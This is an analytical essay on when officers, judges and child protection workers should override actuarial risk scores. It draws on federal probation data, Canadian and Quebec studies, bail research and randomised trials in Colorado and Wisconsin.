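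Part of the difficulty is that the outcome is rare. About 3% of this group, or 30 people in every 1,000, had a new arrest for a sexual offence within three years. If a fairly good tool placed half of those 30 in its top fifth, that fifth would contain 200 people, of whom 15 would have such an arrest and 185 would not. Even so, the agency could concentrate on 200 people rather than 1,000, which a blanket override doesn't allow.

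Overrides can also make specialised tools less accurate. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* summarises a study of 650 people convicted of sex offences who left Minnesota prisons in 2012. Staff there frequently overrode a score designed to predict sexual reoffending, and their changes significantly worsened its predictions.

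### When the harm would be graver

The argument from severity is stronger because it can justify treating a group differently even if the score is perfectly accurate. Intensive supervision is justified when *p* × *h* × *e* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of a new offence, *h* the harm it would do, *e* the share of such offences that supervision prevents, and *c* the expense of supervision plus its burden on the person. Suppose an agency thinks intensive supervision is justified when the chance of an ordinary new offence is at least 20%. If it regards a sexual offence against a child as ten times as harmful, and supervision prevents the same share of both, the threshold for that offence is 2%. A group with a 3% chance would then qualify, even though nearly everyone in it would be at low risk of arrest.

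Many officers may well mean something like this when they say they would rather err on the side of caution.

That reasoning supports a lower threshold for acting, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to offend. A man with a 1% chance of offending would still fall below the 2% threshold, so the agency would need to work out who in the group is above it.

Recording the whole group as "high risk" also hides the reason for the decision. Someone who later reads Hale's file could not tell whether he was likely to offend or whether an unlikely offence would be very serious. With a separate severity rating, the agency could set supervision based on both likelihood and severity. The federal system took a step in this direction in 2017, when it added its assessment of violence. Officers now place people in one of 12 categories that reflect the chance of any new offence and the chance of a violent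 one. The violence assessment is still a forecast rather than a severity rating, but it forecasts a more harmful kind of offence.

A severity rating should reflect the offence a person might commit next, which may not resemble the last one. In the 2016 federal data, officers moved 1,272 people from low to high risk, about nine in ten of them because of a sex offence. Within a year, 0.6% were arrested for a violent offence, a category that included rape and sexual assault. That was the same rate as for people who stayed at low risk, compared with 8.7% for people whose scores placed them at high risk.

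Those figures may understate the danger, because intensive supervision may have prevented some offences and victims often don't report sexual abuse. Cohen cites a meta-analysis of people convicted of offences involving sexual images of children, in which about 12% had an official record of a contact offence but 55% admitted to one. Officers therefore have good reason to look beyond the criminal record, but this gap concerns past offences and doesn't show which people will offend again.

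The severity argument is strongest for California's child protection categories. A baby can't report abuse or get away from it, and another injury could be fatal. An agency may reasonably visit such a family often even if another injury is unlikely. It could set the number of visits by the child's age and the severity of the injury, and keep the "very high" label for families who are very likely to come back to its attention.

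### When officers need time to investigate

An officer who has just received a case may not know whether the person has committed offences other than the image offence. The federal policy in force at the time of the 2016 study recommended placing people with sex offences at the highest level while officers looked into their history. Officers were then supposed to lower the level of anyone who didn't belong there. A change of level addresses this justification for an override better than it addresses the others, provided the change is temporary.

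Cohen found that officers typically kept people convicted of image offences at the highest supervision levels even after several assessments. These people's supervision terms averaged 98 months, so a precaution meant for the first few weeks could last for years. The policy gave officers little reason to lower a level, because doing so meant deciding that someone was not dangerous, and the officer might take the blame for a later offence.

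The agency changed its policy in December 2017. Its researchers describe the old rule inconsistently. According to the 2020 study, officers could choose to move people with sex offences to the highest levels, but Cohen says that they had to do so for image offences. Under the new policy, officers should consider the group's known reoffending rates, the PCRA level and what they learn during supervision. Cohen and colleagues add that officers must now wait for a thorough background investigation before assigning a level.

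The change seems to have made little difference. Among nearly 6,900 people convicted of image offences and assessed in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, officers overrode the risk level for 96%, moving nearly all of them to moderate or high. The period began about 14 months before the new policy, but assuming cases arrived at a steady rate, the override rate after the change would still have been about 95% even if officers had overridden every earlier case.

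An expiry date like San Luis Obispo's might work better than encouragement, because the officer would need a reason to continue the precaution rather than to stop it.

### Leniency toward young defendants

Judges in Virginia were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of the state's introduction of risk scores for felony sentencing. Overall, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. Judges used the scores less over time, and the tool didn't produce the improvement in public safety that its designers had expected.

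The judges may have shown this leniency while accepting the scores. A 19-year-old may be more likely than a 45-year-old to reoffend but deserve less punishment because he is less to blame for what he did. A judge can give him a shorter sentence without disputing the forecast, so there is no reason to record him as low risk. Doing so would hide the fact that, because of the leniency, some young people will commit offences that prison would have prevented.

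Under the federal rule, officers may raise the supervision level of young people with long criminal histories, partly because of their youth, whereas youth made Virginia's judges more lenient. The two practices can be consistent, because probation officers decide how closely to supervise someone, while judges also decide how much to punish. But an agency that uses one score for both purposes will need to say which decisions youth should affect, and how.

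### Women, Indigenous people and *Ewert v. Canada*

A score can also be less reliable for a group that was small in the data its developers used. Palo Alto University's *YASI’s Provides High Predictive Validity for Recidivsm in Youth Offenders* describes a youth risk tool that predicted well overall but less accurately for girls. Moving every girl up or down a level would not help, because it would leave them ranked in almost the same order. A tool designed for women, such as the WRNA, may do better because it can cover different factors, including trauma and unsafe relationships.

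The leading case on this problem is *Ewert v. Canada*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2018. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used, including the VRAG and the Static-99. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people. The service had known about such concerns since 2000 but had not done the research to settle them.

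The majority ruled that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it used about prisoners was accurate. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, partly because the evidence didn't show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The court therefore had no basis for requiring a lower level for every Indigenous prisoner, and it didn't ban the tools. It expected the service to research whether the tools were biased, and to change or stop using them if the findings made that necessary.

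*Ewert* is thus a ruling about testing rather than overrides. It also shows why a blanket adjustment would be premature, since nobody knows whether to adjust scores up or down until someone has measured the error. The error may also vary within the group. Palo Alto University's *YLS/CMI cross-cultural validity uncertain for low-risk Indigenous youth* reports doubts about one youth tool in Australia, particularly for Indigenous young people with low scores. If only the scores at one end of the scale are wrong, adjusting the whole group's scores would introduce errors at the other end.

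Leaving overrides to individual assessors hasn't solved the problem either. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2015 study of the LS/CMI in which overrides made predictions of general and violent reoffending significantly worse for both the 1,692 Indigenous Canadians and the 24,758 other people it covered.

### When to repair the formula

If a score is consistently and measurably wrong about a group, the agency can correct the formula. Arbour, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores*, looked for such errors in all 45,535 LS/CMI assessments conducted in Quebec between 2008 and 2015. They trained a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, to estimate each person's chance of reoffending within two years. They then compared those estimates with those implied by the ordinary scores and levels, paying particular attention to age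 and gender.

The clearest error was that the LS/CMI levels overestimated older people's risk by about 10 percentage points. Arbour and colleagues found that this happened because the score leaves out age, treats items as equally important when they are not, and discards or simplifies some of the information that assessors collect. They used the model's estimates to design new risk categories that avoided the error.

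If a Quebec officer were supervising Hale, who is 58, the officer might notice that older people on the caseload rarely reoffend and lower his level, while a colleague might leave a similar man's level unchanged. A policy override could lower everyone over a certain age, but it would move a man with a 2-point error as far as a man with a 15-point error. Adding age to the formula, as the PCRA already does, would apply the correction to everyone in proportion to the measured effect, and researchers could check it against later cases.

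An agency can make such a repair only if it has enough cases. If 30% of a group reoffend, an estimate from a sample of 400 people will be within about 4.5 percentage points of the true rate 19 times out of 20, which is close enough to detect an error of 10 points. With 40 people, the margin is about 14 points, and an apparent error of 10 points could easily be due to chance. A small agency would need to combine its records with those of other agencies, and even that may not be enough for very small groups.

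The law may also restrict which facts a formula can use. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed COMPAS to use gender because it made the scores more accurate. Another court might see this as discrimination, and using ethnicity would be even harder to defend. If an agency can't use such a fact in the formula, a policy override is unlikely to avoid the objection, since changing people's risk levels because of their gender or ethnicity treats them differently just as openly. The agency can instead look for the items that cause the error. For example, if a question about employment predicts reoffending among men but not women, the agency could replace it with one that predicts it for both.

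## Whether adjusted risk levels predict better

Most researchers who have compared risk levels adjusted by officers with the levels the score produced have found that the adjusted levels predict new arrests worse. If officers' adjustments corrected the score's mistakes, the adjusted levels should predict better. Researchers can make this comparison wherever an agency keeps both levels on record.

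*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025), published in *Psychology, Public Policy, and Law*, pools results from earlier studies to estimate predictive accuracy before and after an override. The reviewers searched academic journals and the "gray" literature outside them for English-language studies that dealt with both overrides and predictive accuracy, and found 21, covering eight tools used with adults and young people. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the original risk levels had an AUC of 0.674 and the adjusted levels had an AUC of 0.593.

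The 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.638 to 0.711 before the override and from 0.540 to 0.646 after it, so the adjusted levels still predicted better than chance. The slight overlap between the intervals is a poor guide to whether accuracy really fell, because both describe the same people sorted in two ways. The federal data include the number of people officers moved between each pair of levels, so they can show how accuracy was lost, which an average over eight tools can't.

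### The federal figures

For their 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues used the initial PCRA assessments made between August 2012 and July 2017 for 259,571 people in all 94 federal districts. They compared each person's original and adjusted levels with any new arrest in the next 24 months, excluding arrests for breaking the rules of supervision.

Officers overrode the risk level of 27,480 people, or 10.6% of the caseload, and about 99% of the changes were upward. The people whose levels they changed were lower risk than the caseload as a whole. Nearly half had scored low, compared with about a third of the caseload, and 15.0% had a new arrest, compared with 18.9% of the caseload. This is partly because high is the top level, so officers could only adjust the roughly 22,000 people who scored high downward, and they did this for 33 people.

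| Type of override | People | Ended at high | AUC of original levels | AUC of adjusted levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence policy | 12,321 | 93% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 70% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 31% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 62% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Predictive accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount for every type of override. It fell most where officers moved nearly everyone to the same risk level. It fell much less for discretionary overrides, which come closest to the case-by-case judgement that supporters of overrides want to protect.

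The next table uses arrest rates to show how overrides affected the ranking. It groups the same 27,480 people first by the level their score produced and then by the level their officer chose.

| Level | People, original level | People, adjusted level | New arrest within 24 months, original level | New arrest within 24 months, adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,766 | 175 | 7.0% | 9.7% |
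| Low/moderate | 9,452 | 5,503 | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 5,229 | 4,801 | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 33 | 17,001 | 18.2% | 16.9% |

The rate of new arrests was four times as high among people originally scored moderate as among those scored low. Only 33 people originally scored high, which is too few to tell us much. After adjustment, the moderate and high levels held four fifths of the group and had exactly the same rate of new arrests.

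Mixing people from different original risk levels explains almost all of this flattening. Of the 17,001 people whom officers placed at high risk, about 6,000 had scored low, 5,800 low/moderate and 5,100 moderate. If officers had picked the same number of people at random from each original level, the group's arrest rate would have been about 17.3%. The actual rate was 16.9%.

The same calculation for discretionary overrides alone is more telling, since officers had no list to follow. They placed 4,153 people in the high-risk level. Choosing people at random from the same original levels would have produced an arrest rate of about 21.5%, and the actual rate was 21.7%. An officer who moved one low-risk person up a single level and another straight to high presumably thought the second was more dangerous, but the arrest rates show almost no sign of that difference.

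### Whether officers chose riskier people

A falling AUC among overridden people doesn't prove that the overrides were wrong. Suppose officers find 100 people at the three lower levels who belong at high, and move them all there. All 100 changes are correct, but the AUC within the group is now 0.5 because everyone is at the same level.

This problem may affect *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory*, in which prediction fell to chance level among the roughly 136 young people whose risk level officers had changed. Officers were more likely to override the level of those who scored near the top of the moderate range. If most of them moved up to high, they would have had the same adjusted level whether or not the officers were right.

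A fairer test also compares the overridden group with everyone else. Cohen and colleagues paired overridden people with people who had kept their level and were alike in age, sex, race, federal district and scores on each part of the PCRA. They found a partner for 94% of the people with discretionary overrides. Readers can use the regression results to estimate how often the partners had a new arrest at each level, but only roughly, because the published figures are rounded.

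| Original level | New arrest, level kept | New arrest, discretionary override |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About 6.5% | 7.4% |
| Low/moderate | About 17% | 20.6% |
| Moderate | About 27% | 29.3% |

Officers using their own discretion seem to have picked people who were slightly riskier than their scores suggested. This counts in the officers' favour, though the fall in AUC obscures it.

But the difference was too small to justify a change of level. As with the 12-month figures, a higher level is more accurate only if a group's true rate is above the midpoint between the two levels. Among people who scored low, the overridden group's rate was 7.4%, well below the midpoint of about 12%. The overridden group at low/moderate came closest, with a rate of 20.6% against a midpoint of about 22%. Among those who scored moderate, the rate was 29.3%, and the midpoint between moderate and high is about 32%.

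People with sex offence overrides don't show even this small excess. Their arrest rates by original level were 6.5%, 16.2% and 25.0%, about the same as or lower than those of people who kept their level. The 2016 federal study had already found that overridden people had new arrests at similar rates to others at their original level over 12 months.

### The effect on a whole caseload

The fall from 0.67 to 0.56 is only among the one person in ten whose level changed. The rest kept their level, so their ranking against each other can't change, and any measure that includes them will move much less. If everyone who kept their level had new arrests at about the same rates as the matched partners, the AUC for all 259,571 people would have fallen from about 0.69 to about 0.67. Discretionary overrides alone would have lowered it by less than 0.01.

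An agency that quoted only the figures for overridden people would therefore exaggerate how much its risk levels had deteriorated. But the caseload figure can understate the problem, because an AUC doesn't measure how many people are affected or how many hours officers spend supervising them. Overrides increased the number of people at the high level from about 22,000 to about 39,000. Around 14,000 of the 17,000 people added had no new arrest in the following two years, and officers had to find the time to supervise them all as high risk.

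The difference between the two measures helps explain why studies seem to disagree about how much harm overrides do. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, tested Ohio's general tool for young people on a weighted sample of 11,008. Officers had overridden only 7% of cases, though the rate varied between counties. The original levels predicted better than the adjusted ones, but Cohen and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant. Because 93% of the sample had the same level before and after overrides, even poor overrides were unlikely to produce a large difference.

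Overrides were more common in Ontario. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, analysed records on 40,539 people assessed with the province's version of Andrews and Bonta's inventory. Assessors had changed the risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of the changes were upward. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

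Cohen and colleagues recount a smaller study from Quebec, in which Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent examined 3,646 people on probation or released from custody. Assessors who overrode the risk levels mostly lowered them instead of raising them, with 144 people moved down and 93 moved up. The AUC still fell among those 237 people, so excessive caution can't fully explain why overrides failed to improve prediction.

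Some of these researchers had a stake in the tools they tested. Lowenkamp helped build the PCRA, and Wormith received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI. A developer might prefer to find that practitioners can't improve on the formula. But the comparison leaves little room for bias, because the original and adjusted risk levels were on file before the studies began and the outcomes came from official records.

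### Counting the same fact twice

Officers' changes may have added so little because many of their reasons, as in the 2016 study, repeated facts that the PCRA already scores. When Cohen and colleagues coded the written explanations for 11,502 discretionary overrides, such facts made up over half of the reasons, and drug or alcohol problems were again the most common, at 25%.

Cohen and colleagues call this double counting, and MHS warns against it as double dipping. For example, a person might have 2 points, one for drugs and one for being single. The low/moderate level begins at 6 points, so an officer who raises this person to that level because of the drug problem is treating it as worth 5 points instead of 1, far more weight than the developers' data gave it.

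The researchers suspect that officers think the tool gives too little weight to drug use, since many of the explanations described long addictions or repeated failures to get treatment. The slightly higher arrest rates among people with discretionary overrides fit that view. But moving someone up a full level, from low to low/moderate, implies that their chance of a new arrest is about 10 percentage points higher than the score indicates. The people whom officers moved from low had an arrest rate only about one percentage point higher than that of their matched partners.

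Officers can also double count a factor without intending to. Cohen and colleagues quote Hamilton's (2015) warning that the decision maker may not be "cognizant of the overlap". An interview about someone's drug use is vivid, while the point added for it is one of many in the total score. When the officer later looks at the risk level, the interview can feel like new information, even though the score already counts the drug use.

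Overrides among young people in Quebec follow a similar pattern. Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, studied 597 young people in one metropolitan area. Practitioners were more likely to raise the risk level of those who had scored worse on criminal history, friends, personality and attitudes, all of which the tool already measures. Practitioners looking for facts the score had missed would have less reason to concentrate on these young people.

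Another 36% of the federal discretionary overrides belonged under the agency's policy categories, the same mislabelling as in the 2016 data. Officers could have ticked a box for these but wrote long accounts instead. Cohen and colleagues think officers may have felt that ticking a box meant giving up their professional judgement. With so many overrides based on facts already scored or categories already listed, few could have rested on the rare, decisive facts that Meehl had in mind.

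Some of the remaining reasons, such as location monitoring, again concerned workload rather than risk. In nearly 10% of the explanations, officers cited the fact that the person was new to supervision. Because the study looked at first assessments, this was probably true of a great many people in it and would have done little to distinguish them from one another.

In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2023) reached the related conclusion, about adults in Quebec, that practitioners use overrides when they see a gap between the predicted risk and what managing the case requires. They used decision trees, which split people into ever smaller groups by their characteristics, to find out who was most likely to have an override among the 15,744 people in the study that MHS describes. The overrides clustered in a few specific combinations of circumstances.

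If so, an AUC partly measures something practitioners were not trying to do. An officer who raises a man's risk level to make time to monitor his location may be planning the work sensibly, but recording the workload separately would meet the same need without changing the forecast.

### Whether closer supervision hides correct overrides

The most serious objection to all these studies is that an override can change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose Hale's officer raises him to low/moderate, visits more often and talks to his employer, and Hale drops his planned fraud because he knows someone is watching. The officer was right about the danger, but Hale is recorded as a low/moderate case with no arrest, so researchers count the override as a mistake.

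Cohen and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that effective supervision can't explain the low arrest rates at the adjusted levels, because the total arrest rate was 15.0% whether one sorts people by original or adjusted level. In their view, overrides only moved the same people into different categories.

The reply fails because the two totals have to match. Both are counts of the same arrests among the same 27,480 people, and sorting people differently does not change how many of them the police arrested.

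Suppose officers raise 100 people from low to high risk. If 40 of them would have been arrested again and closer supervision prevents 30 of those arrests, the officers were right to raise the group's risk level. If only 10 would have been arrested again and supervision makes no difference, the officers were wrong. The records show 10 arrests in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the 10% arrest rate alone whether the officers were right.

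The study's matched comparison is a much better test. People whom officers raised to a risk level can be compared with people whose scores put them there, because officers contacted both groups about equally often in the 2016 data. If the raised group had been just as dangerous, and supervision had worked equally well on both groups, their arrest rates should have been about equal.

About 17% of people whose risk level was raised to high had a new arrest, compared with close to 40% of matched people who had scored high. Across all levels, the odds of a new arrest were 57% lower for people with overrides than for matched people under the same level of supervision, so supervision can't account for a gap that large.

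This shows that the raised people were less dangerous than others at their new level, but they might still have been too dangerous for their old one. For people who scored low and were moved to low/moderate at officers' discretion, low was fairly clearly the more accurate level, however effective the supervision is, as long as it works about equally well on everyone. Of this group, 7.6% had a new arrest, compared with about 17% of the matched people who had scored low/moderate. Even if low/moderate supervision prevented every arrest among ordinary low-risk people, so that their arrest rate was zero, the raised group's 7.6% would be closer to zero than to 17%.

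The objection is stronger for people who scored low/moderate. Officers raised about 2,900 of them by one level for discretionary reasons, and this group's arrest rate came close to justifying a higher level. If the extra supervision prevented even a tenth of their new arrests, their underlying rate would have been about 23%, just past the midpoint. The federal figures can't rule that out. The finding that overrides worsen prediction is therefore much more certain for people who scored low than for those who scored low/moderate.

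Supervision may also work better for the people whose risk level officers choose to raise. An officer might raise the risk level of someone with a drug problem because a treatment place is available and the person is willing to go. If the treatment works, that person's chance of arrest falls more than it would for most people at the higher level. The matching can't account for this because it used scores and demographic facts, not what the officer knew. It also left out the type of offence, because few people without a sex offence override had a sex offence, so matching on it would have excluded many cases. But expecting someone to respond well to treatment is a reason to provide it, not to record a higher risk.

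The bias could also favour overrides. McCafferty cites evidence that young people can offend more when the justice system overestimates their risk and treats them accordingly. Closer supervision may also uncover offences that would otherwise be missed. Either effect would add arrests among people whose risk level was wrongly raised, making officers look more accurate than they were. Accounting for supervision would therefore not necessarily strengthen the case for overrides.

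Downward overrides have the same problem in reverse. If an assessor correctly lowers someone's level and the lighter supervision gives that person an opportunity to offend, the override will look like a bad prediction. This may have affected the Quebec result too, since most of the overrides there were downward.

An experiment could settle much of the question. Officers would record every override they wanted, and the agency would put a randomly chosen half into effect. The other half would show what happens to people whom officers consider too risky for their level when their supervision doesn't change. Federal officers made about 5,100 discretionary changes from low to low/moderate in almost five years, or roughly 1,000 a year, so one year of enrollment would leave about 500 people at low. If 7% of them were rearrested within 24 months, the margin of error would be about two percentage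 points, small enough to distinguish that rate from the 12% at which the officers' changes would have been justified. The agency would have to exempt urgent cases, such as a credible threat against a named person.

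## Whether people who can override a score decide better than the score alone

Adjusted risk levels usually predict worse than the original ones, but a risk level matters mainly because of the decision it leads to. Bail judges and child protection workers often see a score and then decide whether to detain someone or investigate a family, so they can go against the score without changing a recorded risk level. Two strong studies of such decisions seem to contradict each other. In one, most judges did worse than the algorithm they were free to overrule. In the other, child protection workers who could see a score apparently protected children better than workers who couldn't, and perhaps better than the score alone would have.

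*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in the courts, separates three questions: how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, if staff alone get 60 out of 100 cases right, staff with a score get 66, and the score alone gets 70, then staff decide better with the score than without it, but still less accurately than the score alone.

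### Bail judges and the people they detained

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. By law, these judges' only aim is to release most people before trial while keeping misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, low. This makes bail a good test, because there is little dispute about what counts as a better decision.

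Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention only for people with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of those people. They also detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released, counting those who couldn't pay bail. Overall, they went against the algorithm in 18% of cases.

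Someone in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new offence in the city, so nobody knows what the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail would have done if released. This makes it hard to compare the judges with the algorithm, which would have released many of these defendants. Depending on whether the researchers assumed that all of them would have behaved well or all badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

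The researchers filled this gap using the way the court assigns cases. Judges rotate through shifts, so among people arrested at about the same time and place, which judge each person gets is close to chance. All the judges therefore see a similar mix of people, yet some release about 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. From this they estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested if everyone had been released. Repeating this for people below each score cut-off gave an estimate for any group the algorithm might release. The line rarely had to extend far, since some judges released almost everyone with a low score.

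The comparison also had to be fair to strict and lenient judges. A judge who releases 75% of defendants may see less misconduct than an algorithm that releases 85%, because more people are in jail. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants and 13 of them commit misconduct, while only 11 of the 80 with the lowest scores would have done so, the judge has picked the wrong people to release. Leniency can't explain the difference, because the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people.

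On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. These estimates are fairly reliable. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, but this figure is much less certain, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%.

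Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% and 10% figures in the 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, and again found that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The more detailed figures here come from their 2023 working paper.

The researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges cared more about violence than about missed court dates, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They also checked whether judges only looked like poor forecasters because they had aims the law doesn't allow, such as sparing people with jobs or families. They repeated the comparison within groups of defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

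### What the better judges did with private information

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and they treated the facts it already used, such as age and criminal record, in almost the same way. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not use. The worse judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were more likely to release people when a pretrial officer had recorded a warning about them, although these warnings did predict misconduct.

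The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Some defendants had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. In the four shifts after hearing such a case, the worse judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the other defendants they saw, while the better judges' release rate barely changed.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and a defendant's finances, and less to race. Their decisions fit these answers. They set money bail about 10 percentage points less often, and more often required supervision or set conditions about drugs and alcohol.

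That last difference suggests another possible explanation. If a treatment condition keeps someone sober enough to come to court, the defendants released by the judge who ordered it will have a lower misconduct rate, even if the judge was no better at predicting their behavior. Some of what Angelova and colleagues measure as skill at choosing whom to release may therefore be skill at helping people after release. That skill is just as valuable to a court, but it is a better reason to let judges choose release conditions than to let them override a risk score.

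### Child protection teams with and without a score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five child protection workers, led by a supervisor, meet there every weekday morning to discuss new reports of abuse or neglect. They investigate about 30% of the families. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which estimated the chance that the agency would remove the child to foster care within two years. For the other families, the same screen showed no score. Families reported again stayed in the same group. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

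The tool made no recommendations, and teams didn't have to consult it, though their notes recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one. Teams made the final decision in both groups, so the trial tested whether a score helps people who already have full discretion, not whether they should have that discretion.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's own judgements. There were 16.6 hospital admissions or visits for injury per 100 children without the score and about 13.2 with it, a fall of 21%. This result is uncertain because, if the score made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068). The plausible range for the effect runs from seven fewer per 100 children to slightly more.

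The other results vary in strength:

| Outcome | Change with the score | p-value | Planned in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions | 21% lower | 0.068 | Yes |
| Index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 | The six parts, but not the index |
| Children in the worst 1% on that index | 60% fewer | 0.004 | No |

Children removed to foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, so a fall of 0.05 is about a ninth of that gap. All six parts of the index fell, which is reassuring, but none of the falls was statistically significant at the 5% level. The trial found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, and it was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

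Teams with the score seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They investigated no more families than teams without it, and they investigated high-scoring families no more often. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes recorded uncertainty. Teams with the score also mentioned recent changes in the family's circumstances more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new report added.

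### What the score would have done alone

Colorado law did not allow the score to decide by itself, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if it had. They took the families whose teams had seen no score, ranked the children by their hidden scores and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%. When the team's decision matched the ranking, they already knew the outcome. If a child had been investigated but ranked below the top 30%, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. If a child ranked in the top 30% but had not been investigated, they tried a range of values for how much good an investigation would have done.

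The second assumption favours the algorithm, since some of those investigations presumably protected a child. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone for any realistic estimate of an investigation's benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, people and algorithm together would outperform automation. This comparison is too weak to establish that, though it leans that way, and it does not support the idea that the teams' discretion did harm.

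Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should have required an investigation above some score. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when the team had no score. Requiring investigations would have reached some badly harmed children in that group. When the team did have the score, later harm averaged only 0.1 standard deviations above the mean, so teams had already found most of those children and a requirement would have added little. This difference is also uncertain (p = 0.07).

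### A mandatory rule and a faulty score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a rule of this kind in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the rule. A hotline worker sees a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance of foster care and of another report. If any child's foster care score is 18 or more, the system labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. Below that threshold, the worker can decide either way without approval.

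The tool changed which cases workers investigated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up to an earlier paper of the same title, found that the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for cases above the threshold and fell from 61% to 49% for the rest. Workers still didn't investigate nearly a quarter of the cases above the threshold, although a system fault meant the label didn't always appear.

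That fault created an unplanned test of human oversight. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, as if a family had no relevant history, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later calculated what each score should have been and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Workers could do this without knowing about the fault because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could see that a low score didn't fit.

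The follow-up gives reason to treat the finding with caution. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher than for cases that had the same correct score and displayed it accurately. If workers had only been correcting for the error, the odds should have been about equal. The families affected by the fault probably differed in other ways that worried workers, and Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the errors were not random. They also found slight signs that workers relied too much on the system when it wrongly labelled a case mandatory.

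The right remedy for a data error is to correct it, as even opponents of overrides accept. But the county took some time to discover the error, and if it had followed the scores automatically, it would have passed over some families in the meantime. This is a good reason to let someone depart from a score that looks wrong before anyone has worked out why.

### A randomised trial with a judge in Wisconsin

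*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses age and roughly eight facts about a person's criminal history to score their risk of missing court, being arrested again and being arrested for a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen set of cases and decided the others without it.

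Random assignment handles missing outcomes differently from the bail study. Suppose that, in 100 cases without the score, the judge releases 70 people and 20 of them get into trouble. In 100 similar cases with the score, the judge releases 68 and 19 get into trouble. About the same number of people in each group would get into trouble if released, so the judge must have set cash bail for one more of them in the second group. The judge set cash bail for two more people in total, so the other one didn't need it. The score therefore prevented one mistake and caused another. The researchers can calculate this change without knowing the total number of mistakes the judge made.

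In the real trial, seeing the score didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases, and agreed with it only about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it. Following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, because more people would have been given cash bail when they didn't need it.

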